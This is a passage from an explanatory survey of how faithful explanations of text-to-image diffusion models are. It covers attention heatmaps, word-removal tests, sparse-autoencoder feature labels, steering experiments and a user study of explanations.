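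Averaging over seeds causes a different problem because it combines maps from different pictures. Xiao and Legrady's panel for the apple picture averages the maps of 16 generations, and the apple may not be in the same place in all of them. If the two maps above came from two seeds, each would have an entropy of 0.94, and the averaged curve would also show 0.94. But the averaged map has an entropy of 1.19, so it looks more diffuse than the curve implies. Because the averaged map doesn't come from any single picture, a viewer checking one image needs the map from that image's seed.

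Heads also differ from one another, and Park and colleagues tried averaging only the relevant ones. They identified these with an earlier method that compares how strongly each head attends to words for 34 concepts, such as animals and electronics, during many random generations. A head's relevance to a concept depends on how often that concept's words receive the most attention from it. The researchers then generated 100 images of ten kinds of animal with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the maps with outlines from an automatic segmentation program.

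| Heads averaged | Mean IoU at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.754 |
| 20 most relevant to animals | 0.700 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.777 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.741 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.617 |

The gap between the most and least relevant heads is large, so the heads aren't interchangeable. The advantage of the most relevant heads over an average of all heads is small and less certain. It disappears at this threshold with 20 or 40 heads instead of 30, and Park and colleagues chose 30 because it did best on the same 100 images.

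In one picture, generated from the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The average over all attention heads highlighted both. The heads for animals highlighted only the rodent, and the heads for electronics highlighted only the computer mouse. A viewer of the ordinary heatmap could see that "mouse" was linked to two objects, but not that different heads had responded to the two meanings. The analyst picks the concept before seeing the map, so separating the meanings depends on someone having thought of both.

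Another option is to weight the maps when combining them. *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (2026) reports that programs that use diffusion models to outline objects have usually done this with hand-tuned weights. It proposes setting the weights automatically from each map's estimated contribution to the generation. Hand-tuned weights that make outlines neater favour maps that look right, regardless of how the model used the word.

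### Maps for diffusion transformers

In diffusion transformers such as Flux, the joint attention among words and image patches still includes weights from patches to words. *RegionRoute* (2026) extracts these weights for a phrase such as "pixel-art style" in Flux.1-Kontext and averages them over layers, heads and the tokens of the phrase. The resulting map resembles DAAM's, but *RegionRoute* also trains the model to make this map match an outline of the target object. A neat map from the trained model is therefore partly a result of that training.

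A diffusion transformer's raw attention maps are harder to interpret than a U-Net's. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses a U-Net, every layer receives the same text vectors, whereas a diffusion transformer updates each prompt word's vector at every layer with information from the image and the other words. In a late layer, the vector for "apple" may therefore contain much information about things other than the apple.

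Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, took another route. The user names some concepts, such as "apple", "table" and "background", which need not appear in the prompt. The method sends a vector for each concept through the layers alongside the prompt, using the weights that the model already has for text. The concept vectors draw on the image patches and on one another, but the patches ignore them, so the picture stays the same. At each layer, the method compares the attention outputs, which are the vectors that come out of the attention calculation. For patch outputs oₓ and concept outputs o_c, the map is

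softmax(oₓ o_cᵀ),

averaged over layers. The softmax makes the scores of all the concepts at a patch add up to one.

Helbling and colleagues tested this with a fast version of Flux. On 4,276 photographs that mostly show a single object, their maps reached an mIoU of 71.0, compared with 59.9 for Flux's raw cross-attention and 64.6 for DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL, a later U-Net model. On photographs with several kinds of object, their maps scored 51.4, Flux's cross-attention 27.0 and DAAM 11.0. This second test assigned each patch to the concept with the highest score, which may have hurt DAAM especially, because a word with strong attention everywhere can score highest on patches that belong to another word.

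Part of the advantage came from the final softmax. Without it, the score of 71.0 fell to 65.0, and the score for raw cross-attention fell from 59.9 to 49.9. The softmax also makes each map depend on which other concepts are listed. If the user asks only for "dragon" and "sky" in the apple picture, the two scores at every patch still add up to one, so at least one of the maps must be fairly bright on the apple.

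All of these scores come from real photographs, which Helbling and colleagues passed through the model after adding noise. The scores show that Flux's internal vectors can locate objects, even in pictures that Flux didn't make. When the picture is a generated one, the method could produce a sharp map for "apple" even if the prompt never mentioned an apple, and the concept vector behind the map had no part in making the picture. A viewer who sees the map beside the picture might mistakenly think it shows where the word in the prompt acted.

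Step-by-step displays like Xiao and Legrady's have had little earlier research to draw on for Flux and related models. According to *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), earlier studies of attention in these models mostly dealt with particular tasks or layers and gave no unified view of how attention develops over the denoising steps.

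## Does a heatmap on the right object show what the word did?

A heatmap for "apple" that covers the fruit suggests that the word put the fruit there, but even a perfect outline wouldn't settle what caused it. The software reads the map from the process that draws the apple, so the two may match even if other words or other layers produced the fruit. Xiao and Legrady find attention maps useful for inspecting how the text acts across the image, but they caution that the maps aren't ground-truth masks of objects.

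### Why the map and the object agree

The model matches each word's key against queries that come from the half-finished picture. Once an apple has begun to form in the middle of the grid, the queries there will tend to match the key for "apple", so the heatmap would highlight the apple whatever made it form. The cause may have been the word itself, the other words in the prompt, the starting noise, or self-attention (the layers in which image positions draw on one another instead of on the text).

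Like Helbling and colleagues' method for Flux, OVAM can map a word that was never in the prompt and so had no part in making the picture. *BiasMap* (2025), a study of social biases in Stable Diffusion, explains that OVAM takes the queries from the generation of the picture but computes the keys from a second text, using the model's own weights. If the second text is identical to the prompt, OVAM gives the ordinary attention map. The same calculation therefore produces both kinds of map, and the only difference is that a word in the prompt could have affected the picture. An ordinary map that falls on the right object is no better evidence that the word did affect it.

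A high weight may also have little effect, because the model multiplies it by the word's value vector. A word with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds only 0.09, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds 0.2. The heatmap would show the first word as nine times as strong as the second.

This problem also occurs in other kinds of model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, describes attention as a common but often unfaithful proxy for what a model focuses on. It cites work in which researchers changed a model's attention without affecting its predictions.

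### The same worry about image classifiers

This worry is older than text-to-image models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined heatmaps meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered for an image classifier's answer. It compared several kinds of heatmap with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the classifier or its training data. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the traced outlines.

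Researchers proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. If the map depends on what the model learned, it should change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. In the second test, they trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so that it could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit for this network.

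With two further methods, Adebayo and colleagues measured a change that viewers would have missed. The shape of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in the maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The researchers concluded that visual inspection is a poor guide to whether an explanation is sensitive to the model.

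The conclusions about particular methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the first test depends on the pictures used. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on specially built tasks in which a picture holds several objects and one of them determines the label. The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of classifier, whose maps changed a great deal after randomisation.

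The test is awkward to apply to an image generator. A classifier's picture is an input, so it stays the same when the weights change, but a generator with random weights draws no apple. A tester could instead add noise to a finished picture, pass it through both the trained and the randomised network, and compare the maps. If the map didn't change, it would be useless as an explanation. If it did change, it would depend on the trained model, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the word caused the apple.

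### What attention maps contain

In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the attention maps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain information about a word's meaning as well as where it received attention. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a red car" and "a dog standing in the park", using ten colours, ten animals and 200 seeds for each. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the colour or animal from the attention map alone.

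The averages below cover all ten colours or animals and all 16 attention layers. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Map given to the probe | What the probe had to name | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention for the animal word | Animal | 94% |
| Cross-attention for the colour word | Colour | 86–87% |
| Cross-attention for "car" | Colour | 32% |
| Cross-attention for "a" | Colour | 12% |
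| Self-attention | Animal | 40% |
| Self-attention | Colour | 13% |

The cross-attention maps contain much more than a location. Some of this extra information is specific to the kind of picture, since a probe trained on coloured cars scored only 49% on the colours of other objects.

The figure for "car" matters most to someone reading a heatmap. The text encoder lets the words in a prompt influence one another's vectors, so some of the information about "red" ends up in the vector for "car". The heatmap for "red" would then leave out any effect the word had through the vector for "car". The evidence for this is thinner than for the other rows. Judging by the steps between the reported accuracies, "car" had only about 5 to 12 test maps per colour, and the accuracies range from 9% for blue to 80% for orange.

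A probe shows what information a map contains, but the model may not use that information. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked at what happens when maps change.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the attention map for an object word was on the wrong object. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier by adding noise to a picture and choosing the candidate prompt under which the network predicted the noise best. In a picture of a carrot and an eggplant, the map for "carrot" was on the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot and another object", but moved to the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot and another object". The map also followed the colour in pictures with unnatural colours.

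The second prompt shows that the colour word strongly affected where the map for "carrot" fell. From the first prompt alone, the map would have looked perfect. A viewer who sees an orange carrot, the prompt "an orange carrot" and a bright spot on the carrot can't separate the influence of "orange" from that of "carrot".

The study also compared objects in natural and unnatural colours. With natural colours, the model matched the colour to the right object in 21% of two-object tests and chose the other object's colour in 64%. With unnatural colours, the figures were 62% and 34%. Yet the balance of attention between the two objects followed nearly the same pattern in both sets. Fathi and colleagues conclude that attention follows the colour word regardless of which colours are typical, while the errors that determine the model's answer depend on typical colours. The comparison is imperfect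 because the natural pictures were real and the unnatural ones were generated by DALL-E 3.

These maps come from scoring existing pictures, so they don't directly show what happens when the model draws a carrot from noise. The researchers repeated part of the work on Stable Diffusion 3 and found the same trends in the model's choices, but that check didn't include attention maps. They also had Stable Diffusion 2 redraw one scene, a table beside a round clock. With the prompt "a square table and another object", square forms appeared on the clock while the table hardly changed. When they left out "square", the clock stayed as it was. Although it covers only one scene, this comparison is much stronger evidence of what the word did than a heatmap would be.

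Attention maps can be useful without showing cause. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses maps from the first denoising steps in Flux to predict how good the finished image will be. When the model goes on to draw an object well, the attention for its word settles early on a compact area, but otherwise it may spread over irrelevant areas or shift around. Scattered attention might cause the object to fail, or the object might fail for another reason and leave the attention nowhere to settle. The maps would predict image quality equally well in both cases.

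### Changing the attention itself

A more direct test is to alter the attention and see whether the picture changes. Several image-editing methods do this, although their purpose is better edits rather than better explanations.

Prompt-to-Prompt keeps the layout of a picture while changing a word in its prompt. For example, it generates one picture from a prompt with "dog", then generates another with "rabbit", replacing the attention maps for "rabbit" with the first run's maps for "dog". If the maps contained only locations, this should put a complete rabbit where the dog was.

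When Liu and colleagues replaced the maps in every cross-attention layer, a dog didn't fully become a rabbit, and a black car didn't become coral. Both edits worked when they left those maps unchanged. So the maps affect the picture, but replacing them also carries over some of the old object.

Self-attention had a different role. When the researchers replaced it in all layers, the first picture's structure was preserved so strongly that the edit failed. Replacing it only in layers 4 to 14 let the edit succeed while still preserving the structure. When they replaced only the cross-attention maps, much of the structure was lost. A leopard still resembled the original dog, but the grass around it changed noticeably. The outline of an apple may therefore depend a good deal on layers that a word heatmap leaves out.

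The explanation of why edits fail rests mostly on a few example pictures. The researchers also compared their own method, which changes only self-attention, with Prompt-to-Prompt on larger sets, scoring how well the change in the picture matched the change in the text. Their method did modestly better, scoring 0.266 against 0.245 for 756 changes of car colour and 0.256 against 0.240 for 1,182 changes of animal or object.

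*Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) relies more on cross-attention. Its method first regenerates the picture from the original text to obtain reference maps. It then makes the edit while encouraging the new maps to stay close to the reference maps, which is meant to preserve the picture's structure. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, who overwrote the maps. Encouraging the maps to match may also change other parts of the generation, in which case the maps would serve partly as a measure of how well the structure is preserved.

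Attend-and-Excite deals with words that the model neglects. According to Evirgen, it uses the attention at each denoising step to push the model to include every keyword. Suppose a prompt for a giraffe and a zebra gives only a giraffe, but the zebra appears when the same seed is run with the method switched on. That would be good evidence that the push made the zebra appear, but it wouldn't show that the map for "zebra" in an ordinary successful picture marks where the word acted, because the method changes the process the map was supposed to explain.

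### Removing words from the prompt

Removing a word needs no access to the attention. Evirgen turned the idea into what the dissertation calls a redacted prompt explanation. The method removes random sets of keywords until the picture has changed enough. If P is the full set of keywords, P′ is what remains, and I(P) is the picture made from P, the search stops when

S(I(P), I(P′)) < θ.

S is the similarity of the two pictures, measured with CLIP. Evirgen set the threshold θ by looking at examples and judging whether the change was big enough to infer the missing keywords' influence. The user then sees both prompts with their pictures.

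In one example, the phrases "vector art" and "cyberpunk" seemed to influence the background of a teddy bear image, and their heatmaps highlighted the background too. This is better evidence for the heatmaps than a close match with the original image, because removing the phrases could have left the background unchanged.

The stopping rule is a weakness, though. A search that continues until it finds a large change will eventually find one, even if the missing keywords had no particular effect. Suppose any small change to the wording has a 20% chance of pushing the similarity below θ. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

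1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The user sees only the successful attempt, which may also have removed several keywords at once. Evirgen describes the procedure without mentioning a fixed seed or a comparison with a harmless change of wording.

Both controls are simple on an open model. The tester generates the original and altered pictures from the same seed, and repeats this with several seeds. The tester also rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, for example from "a red apple on a wooden table" to "a red apple on a table made of wood", and measures how much the picture changes.

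Suppose that, over 16 seeds, removing "red" lowers the similarity to the original picture by 0.12 on average, while the neutral rewording lowers it by 0.10. The rewording preserved the meaning, so only the remaining 0.02 might be specific to the word "red".

Whether that 0.02 difference is real depends on how much it varies between seeds. The tester subtracts one drop from the other for each seed and calculates the standard deviation of the 16 differences. If it is 0.08, the standard error of the mean is 0.08/√16 = 0.02, which is as large as the difference itself. If it is 0.02, the standard error is 0.005, and the effect is small but fairly certain.

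A single similarity score can also hide an important effect. Removing "red" may turn the apple green, while the rewording moves the table to the left, and CLIP may score the two changes almost equally. It is better to measure what the explanation predicts, here the colour of the apple. Suppose 13 of the 16 apples stop being red when "red" is removed, but only one does after the rewording. This would be strong evidence that "red" affected the colour, even though the similarity scores barely differ. A person can count the red apples, preferably without knowing which change produced which picture.

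### Many small changes at once

SMILE is a method for explaining a model by changing its input many times and fitting a simpler model to the results. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, extended it to language models and to models that edit images on instruction. For an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the extended method makes many altered versions of the text and runs the editor on each. It measures how far the output has shifted with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Finally, it fits a linear model,

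h(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ,

where each z records whether a word is present. Altered texts that are closer to the original count for more. The coefficients become a heatmap over the words of the instruction, so it shows how much each word mattered but not where in the picture it acted.

Testing several combinations of words can catch effects that erasing one word at a time misses when one word implies another. Take the prompt "a ripe red apple on a wooden table", again with invented numbers. Removing "ripe" or "red" alone shifts the picture by 0.02, but removing both shifts it by 0.30. A linear model fitted to the four cases with equal weights gives each removal an effect of 0.15. That is a better summary than 0.02, but the model's predictions are still off by 0.065 in all four cases, because adding separate effects can't capture one word standing in for the other. Giving less weight to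 the prompt with both words missing shrinks the estimated effects.

Dehghani evaluated the extended method on two editors, Instruct-Pix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo, and reports that the attributions are robust and "human-aligned". The fidelity measure compares the linear model's outputs with those of the real model, which is relevant to faithfulness. But the accuracy measure compares the attributions with ground-truth attributions. If people chose these by deciding which words ought to matter, a high score would show that the explanations are plausible. The image results also come from editing existing pictures, which already fix much of the scene. Removing a word may have less predictable effects when the model has to generate the whole scene from noise.

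### Does removal test the word or the odd prompt?

Removing a word may test how the model handles a strange prompt rather than what the word did. Without "apple", the prompt becomes "a red on a wooden table", which hardly anyone would write. The text encoder also represents the remaining words differently in their new context, so the whole scene may shift. Tang and colleagues avoided altering the input for a similar reason.

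The objection is strongest when removing the word leaves the sentence broken. Dropping "red", or one item from a comma-separated list of keywords, still leaves an ordinary prompt. Replacing a word like "apple" with "pear" makes a more natural comparison than deleting it. The neutral rewording also helps, because it shows roughly how much any change in wording shifts the scene. But it can't correct for the strangeness of a broken sentence unless the control prompt is broken in a similar way.

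Suppressing a word's attention avoids the odd prompt, because the text and all its vectors stay the same. But the weights at each position add up to one, so if "red" has a weight of 0.3 and the tester sets it to zero, the rest add up to only 0.7. Scaling them back up to one raises every other word's weight by 43%, and leaving them alone gives the position less text information than it ever received in training. Suppression may also underestimate the word's effect, since part of what "red" contributes may reach the picture through the vector for "apple", as it seemed to through "car" in the probe experiment.

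For these reasons, more than one kind of change is worth trying. If the apple loses its colour when the tester deletes "red", turns green when the tester replaces "red" with "green", and pales when the tester suppresses the attention to "red", a strange prompt can't explain these changes, because all three prompts are ordinary.

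## How can the label of an internal feature be checked in images?

An attention map takes its name from a word in the prompt, but a feature inside an image generator has no name until a person or a program looks at pictures and chooses one. If a tool shows that a feature called "apple" was active, anyone with access to the model can test that name by generating new pictures.

### How a feature gets its name

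Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) developed the method in *GAN Dissection* using an older kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. It is trained against a second network, which learns to tell its pictures from real ones. The GANs in the study took no prompt and generated scenes such as living rooms, churches and conference rooms.

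Each layer of a GAN contains units, and each unit produces a grid of activations. Bau and colleagues turned the grid into an outline, much as DAAM does with attention maps, and compared it with object outlines from a segmentation program. They named the unit after the object whose outlines overlapped most with its own, measured by intersection over union (IoU). One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. The threshold for a confident label was low, since an IoU just above 0.05 could be enough.

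Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so research on diffusion models has turned to sparse autoencoders. Training one means making this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the list of activations at one grid position, z is the longer list of feature activations that the autoencoder computes from it, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h from z. The term ‖z‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the entries in z, and λ sets the weight of that sum. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. *CASL* (2026) uses this formula on a U-Net. Neither term depends on what a feature means, so training doesn't guarantee that a feature will match anything people have a word for.

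In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion XL, with 5,120 features per block. For one block, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, name the features. They gave it pictures that left the feature inactive, pictures with rising activation, and the pictures with the highest activation, with the inactive regions masked. One label was "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", which a few pictures of spectacles could refute. Another was "Concept of containment or organized enclosure", and it is hard to think of a picture that would refute it. GPT-4o's labels for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory.

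*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) avoids language models because they can miscount objects or name ones that aren't there. It returns to comparing features with outlined objects, now in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and requires an IoU above 0.5.

### What the best examples leave out

Looking only at the images that activate a feature most can make almost any feature seem to have one clear pattern. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) passed photographs of pets through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and collected the ten that activated each feature most. They asked GPT-4o how specific the shared pattern was, and it found a pattern in all but one or two of 100 strongly active features per layer. Kim and colleagues call its answers noisy and relied more on how much the breeds varied among the top photographs. They also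 trained small classifiers on the model's activations. As with the probes of attention maps, none of these tests shows that a given feature helps the model draw a particular breed, such as a Samoyed.

Bau and colleagues compared their automatic labels with people's. Crowd workers looked at the pictures that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer of a GAN that generates living rooms, and gave the units 3,728 labels. For 201 units, at least half of the workers used the same word. The labeling program had a confident label for 154 of these units, and other workers rated 149 of those labels as accurate.

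In one of the five disagreements, people saw mostly sofas in the top 20 pictures and named the unit "sofa". Across 1,000 pictures, the unit was active mostly on ceilings, and the program had labelled it "ceiling". The program's label was counted as wrong, but it differed because it was based on more pictures than the people had seen. People also recognised a unit for the white stripes above and below a letterboxed picture, which the program could not label because it had no word for them.

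Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 pictures, and the 20 that activate it most strongly all show red apples. A labeller who sees only those 20 would label the feature "apple". If only 250 of the 1,000 pictures contain an apple and the rest show tomatoes, lips and red balls, that label is wrong for three quarters of them. Drawing the labeller's examples at random from the whole range of activation would expose the error.

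### Trying new images

The label "apple" fails if the feature is active on tomatoes or inactive on green apples. Surkov and colleagues automatically tested their GPT-4o labels for both kinds of error. For the first, they compared each label with pictures that strongly activated the feature. The average CLIP similarity was 0.21, against 0.12 for random pictures and 0.25 for pictures generated from the label itself, so most labels fitted fairly well. But the strongly activating pictures came from the top 5% for each feature, so the test shares some of the weakness of relying on the best examples.

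In the second test, Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each label. On average, the feature was active somewhere in the image in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. They suggest that it stayed inactive in the other 40% because some labels were imprecise and SDXL Turbo sometimes failed to draw what the prompt asked for. A person could tell these two causes apart by checking whether the picture contains the requested object.

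Tinaz and colleagues used their labels to predict where each object in a new prompt would appear in the image. Predictions from the features active at the first denoising step, when the model's output showed nothing recognisable, reached an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26. This is modest in absolute terms, although they call it surprisingly good. For comparison, marking the entire image as the object scored about 0.20 in Tang and colleagues' test of attention maps, which used different pictures. Tinaz and colleagues' predictions improved until about halfway through the generation and then levelled off.

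### Switching the feature off

A feature that is active on every apple and nothing else may still, like an attention map, only reflect an apple that other parts of the network produce. To find out whether the feature helps produce the apple, the tester sets it to zero, generates the image again from the same seed, and checks what is missing.

Bau and colleagues did this with groups of units, because they found that objects usually depend on more than one. They scored each group by its average causal effect,

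δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)],

where x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units forced on and off, s is the area of the object according to the segmentation program, relative to its usual area, and E is the average over pictures and positions. Suppose trees normally cover 20% of a picture, 30% with the units on and 2% with them off. The effect is then (30 − 2)/20 = 1.4.

Bau and colleagues switched off groups of 20 units in a GAN that generated images of conference rooms. Depending on the group, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. The researchers suspect the GAN had learned that a conference room always has chairs. If an object remains after units are switched off, that is therefore only weak evidence against their label, since other units may also be producing the object.

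The segmentation program did the scoring, but people judged one related experiment. The researchers switched off 20 units that were active on visible flaws in the pictures. Crowd workers found the resulting pictures more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons. Switching off 20 random units instead gave 49.9%, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used human judges much more in *DifFRACT*. They studied the schnell version of FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer that they ran with four denoising steps. They trained transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active features. This let them calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one and draw the result as an attribution graph. Each graph explains one feature's activation at one step, not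 a whole image. In the simplified graphs for image-side features, earlier features accounted for 46% of the signal and error terms for 30%.

Annotators then compared 4,099 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one with some features altered. They answered a fixed question, such as whether the cat had disappeared, without knowing what the researchers had altered. Three people labelled five of the ten experiments, and one person labelled the other five. In the experiments with three annotators, agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.71 to 0.80. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of explanations doesn't apply here, because the annotators never judged the explanation.

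Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat in 72% of generations when done during the first two steps, but never when done during the last two. A tester who tried only the late steps would have wrongly concluded that the features had nothing to do with cats.

In a demonstration on five seeds, outside the blind evaluation, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the features for red in the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table" and got mostly green apples. They did this by multiplying each feature's activation by a number α. Setting α to 0 would have removed the features' contribution, but they used −15, which reversed the original push towards red and made it 15 times as strong. The green apples therefore show that these features can affect the colour, but not that the apple would have changed if the features had merely been absent.

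Changing a feature this strongly might damage any picture, so the test needs a control. In an experiment on reflections in water and mirrors, suppressing the relevant features at α = −30 often weakened the reflection. Suppressing two features that the graph ranked far lower, at the same strength, left all 85 pictures unchanged.

How the images are scored also matters. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red, either alone or with three other features chosen in various ways, on eight prompts for objects in unusual colours. One annotator labelled the images from 30 seeds per prompt.

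| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active together with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

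Choosing features by comparison with a neutral prompt removed the red most often but usually destroyed the object, so checking only for red would have wrongly ranked this method best. Choosing features from the graph did better on the requested colour than choosing features that are often active together, but the difference was not statistically significant. By this annotator's labels, though, the graph method destroyed fewer objects.

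### Turning the feature up

The opposite test adds the feature where it was weak or absent. Each feature has a direction f in the space of activations, and the tester replaces h with

h′ = h + αf,

at every grid position or only at some of them. Researchers call this steering.

Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from an empty prompt with one feature turned on at a time, then compared each picture with the feature's label. The average CLIP similarity was 0.19, close to the 0.21 for pictures that activated the feature naturally. This is a fair test because GPT-4o generated the labels without access to the steered pictures, although no people scored the matches.

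They also examined single features by eye, using a prompt for a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. They turned nine features down and up in the block that adds local details. Six changed the picture as expected and three didn't, including one that was active on pavilions in the pictures that activated it most.

A larger test used pairs of pictures generated from the same noise, such as a pig and a bunny, and moved features from one picture into the other. It measured how close the result came to the new prompt and how far it departed from the original picture. The features did better than the network's individual neurons on eight of the nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which often moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing.

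Location is a demanding test because few things besides the feature would put an object in one particular corner. With the prompt "An apple in a basket", Tinaz and colleagues turned the apple features up in the bottom-right quarter and off elsewhere, and all the apples appeared in that quarter. They could move bees, books and dogs in the same way, but only early in the generation. By contrast, amplifying a feature for a cartoon look rearranged the scene early on, made the picture more cartoonish in the middle, and changed only fine texture at the end. They present these results mainly through example pictures.

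A feature's label may still be correct if changing the feature has no visible effect on the image. When Mazur and colleagues amplified the features for blue in the apple picture, nothing visible changed, but when they also suppressed red, the apple turned blue on three of five seeds. Bau and colleagues could add doors to buildings, in a style that matched each building, but not to the sky or to trees, because later layers cancelled the change. The effect also depends on the strength of the change. In FLUX, amplifying "right" and suppressing "left" at strength 10 moved a red object to the right half of the picture in 85% of generations. At strength 3 almost nothing changed, and at 30 most of the pictures were unrecognisable.

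If amplifying a feature puts apples on empty tables, that strongly supports labeling it an apple feature. But it may have been inactive in the picture the user asked about, or weakly active while other features produced the apple. To find out whether the model relied on it there, the tester has to regenerate that picture from the same seed with the feature set to zero. If the apple vanishes, but survives when the tester instead switches off equally active features with other labels, the model probably did rely on the feature. If the apple stays, the tester can try switching off several apple features together, in case one makes up for another.

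### Labels that hide a mixture

Networks can represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the concepts again, but some of their features still cover several things. Tinaz and colleagues list objects for each feature and summarise the list by averaging the word vectors of the objects' names. If a feature responded to both apples and violins, the average might be close to neither. One of their features was active mostly on beach pictures with both sea and sand. A tester would need pictures of open ocean and of desert to find out whether the feature stands for sea, sand or the combination.

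A feature's effect on an image can also differ from what activates it. Mazur and colleagues found five features in FLUX that were active on words such as "batter" and "glove" but not on "bat". When they suppressed these features in pictures of baseball bats, the object kept its shape but lost its identity as a bat in 87.5% of generations, and annotators mostly saw a plain stick. Someone who had labelled the features from those words would not have expected them to affect a picture with no glove in it.

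Steering can help correct a feature's label, as in the case of features for numbers. On prompts that asked for five objects, FLUX drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, while amplifying those for "five" raised it to 6.44 and those for "seven" to 8.05. These averages are in the right order, but amplifying "five" moved the count further from five, so "more" and "fewer" would describe the features' effects better than exact numbers.

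### How many labels one person can check

Surkov and colleagues' four blocks have 20,480 features in total. One person spending two minutes on each feature's top pictures would need about 683 hours, or 17 working weeks, to look at them all. Mazur and colleagues used 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, almost 1.6 million in total, and looking at those would take 26 years at the same pace. They inspected about 2,000. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded, but the features they report on are not a random sample. A user therefore can't infer from their success rates how likely any other label is to be right.

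Testing a random sample of labels gives an estimate of how many are correct overall. If a person tests 100 randomly chosen labels and 80 are correct, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, so the true share is probably between 72% and 88%. The person still wouldn't know which of the untested labels are wrong. For a single picture, however, only the labels of the features active in it need checking. Someone who wants to know about an apple in the picture can start with the features that are most active on it.

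## What happened when users were given explanations of generated images?

Most people who see an explanation of a generated image just look at it and decide whether it makes sense, and never test it by suppressing a feature or deleting a word. Evirgen ran the largest experiment on what people get from such explanations and later published it with Wang and Chen. It had 473 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Other researchers have tested more elaborate tools, but on far fewer people, and they mostly asked for opinions instead of setting questions with right and wrong answers.

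### Four ways to explain one picture

Evirgen wanted to know how the explanations work for ordinary people, rather than for enthusiasts like the eight whose ideas had inspired them. Before starting, participants had to match two prompts to two images correctly, twice. During the experiment, they had to say whether a prompt belonged to an image. Evirgen excluded people who failed more than 20% of these checks or answered implausibly fast. Participants gave 5,676 answers in all, an average of 12 each.

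Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the images. Evirgen took 516 varied examples from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 14 million images with their prompts, and explained them in four ways. One of these, the redacted prompt, shows what changes when keywords are missing. Another, the keyword heat map, shows where a keyword received attention.

The keyword weights are a list of numbers. For each keyword k, Evirgen found the 20 images in DiffusionDB that CLIP rated closest to it. An image-recognition network turned each of these images into a vector that summarises its content, and the average of the 20 vectors is eₖ. A linear regression then approximates the vector E of the generated picture:

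E ≈ β₀ + β₁e₁ + … + βₙeₙ.

Finally, the method rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

βⱼ′ = (βⱼ − min β) / Σᵢ (βᵢ − min β).

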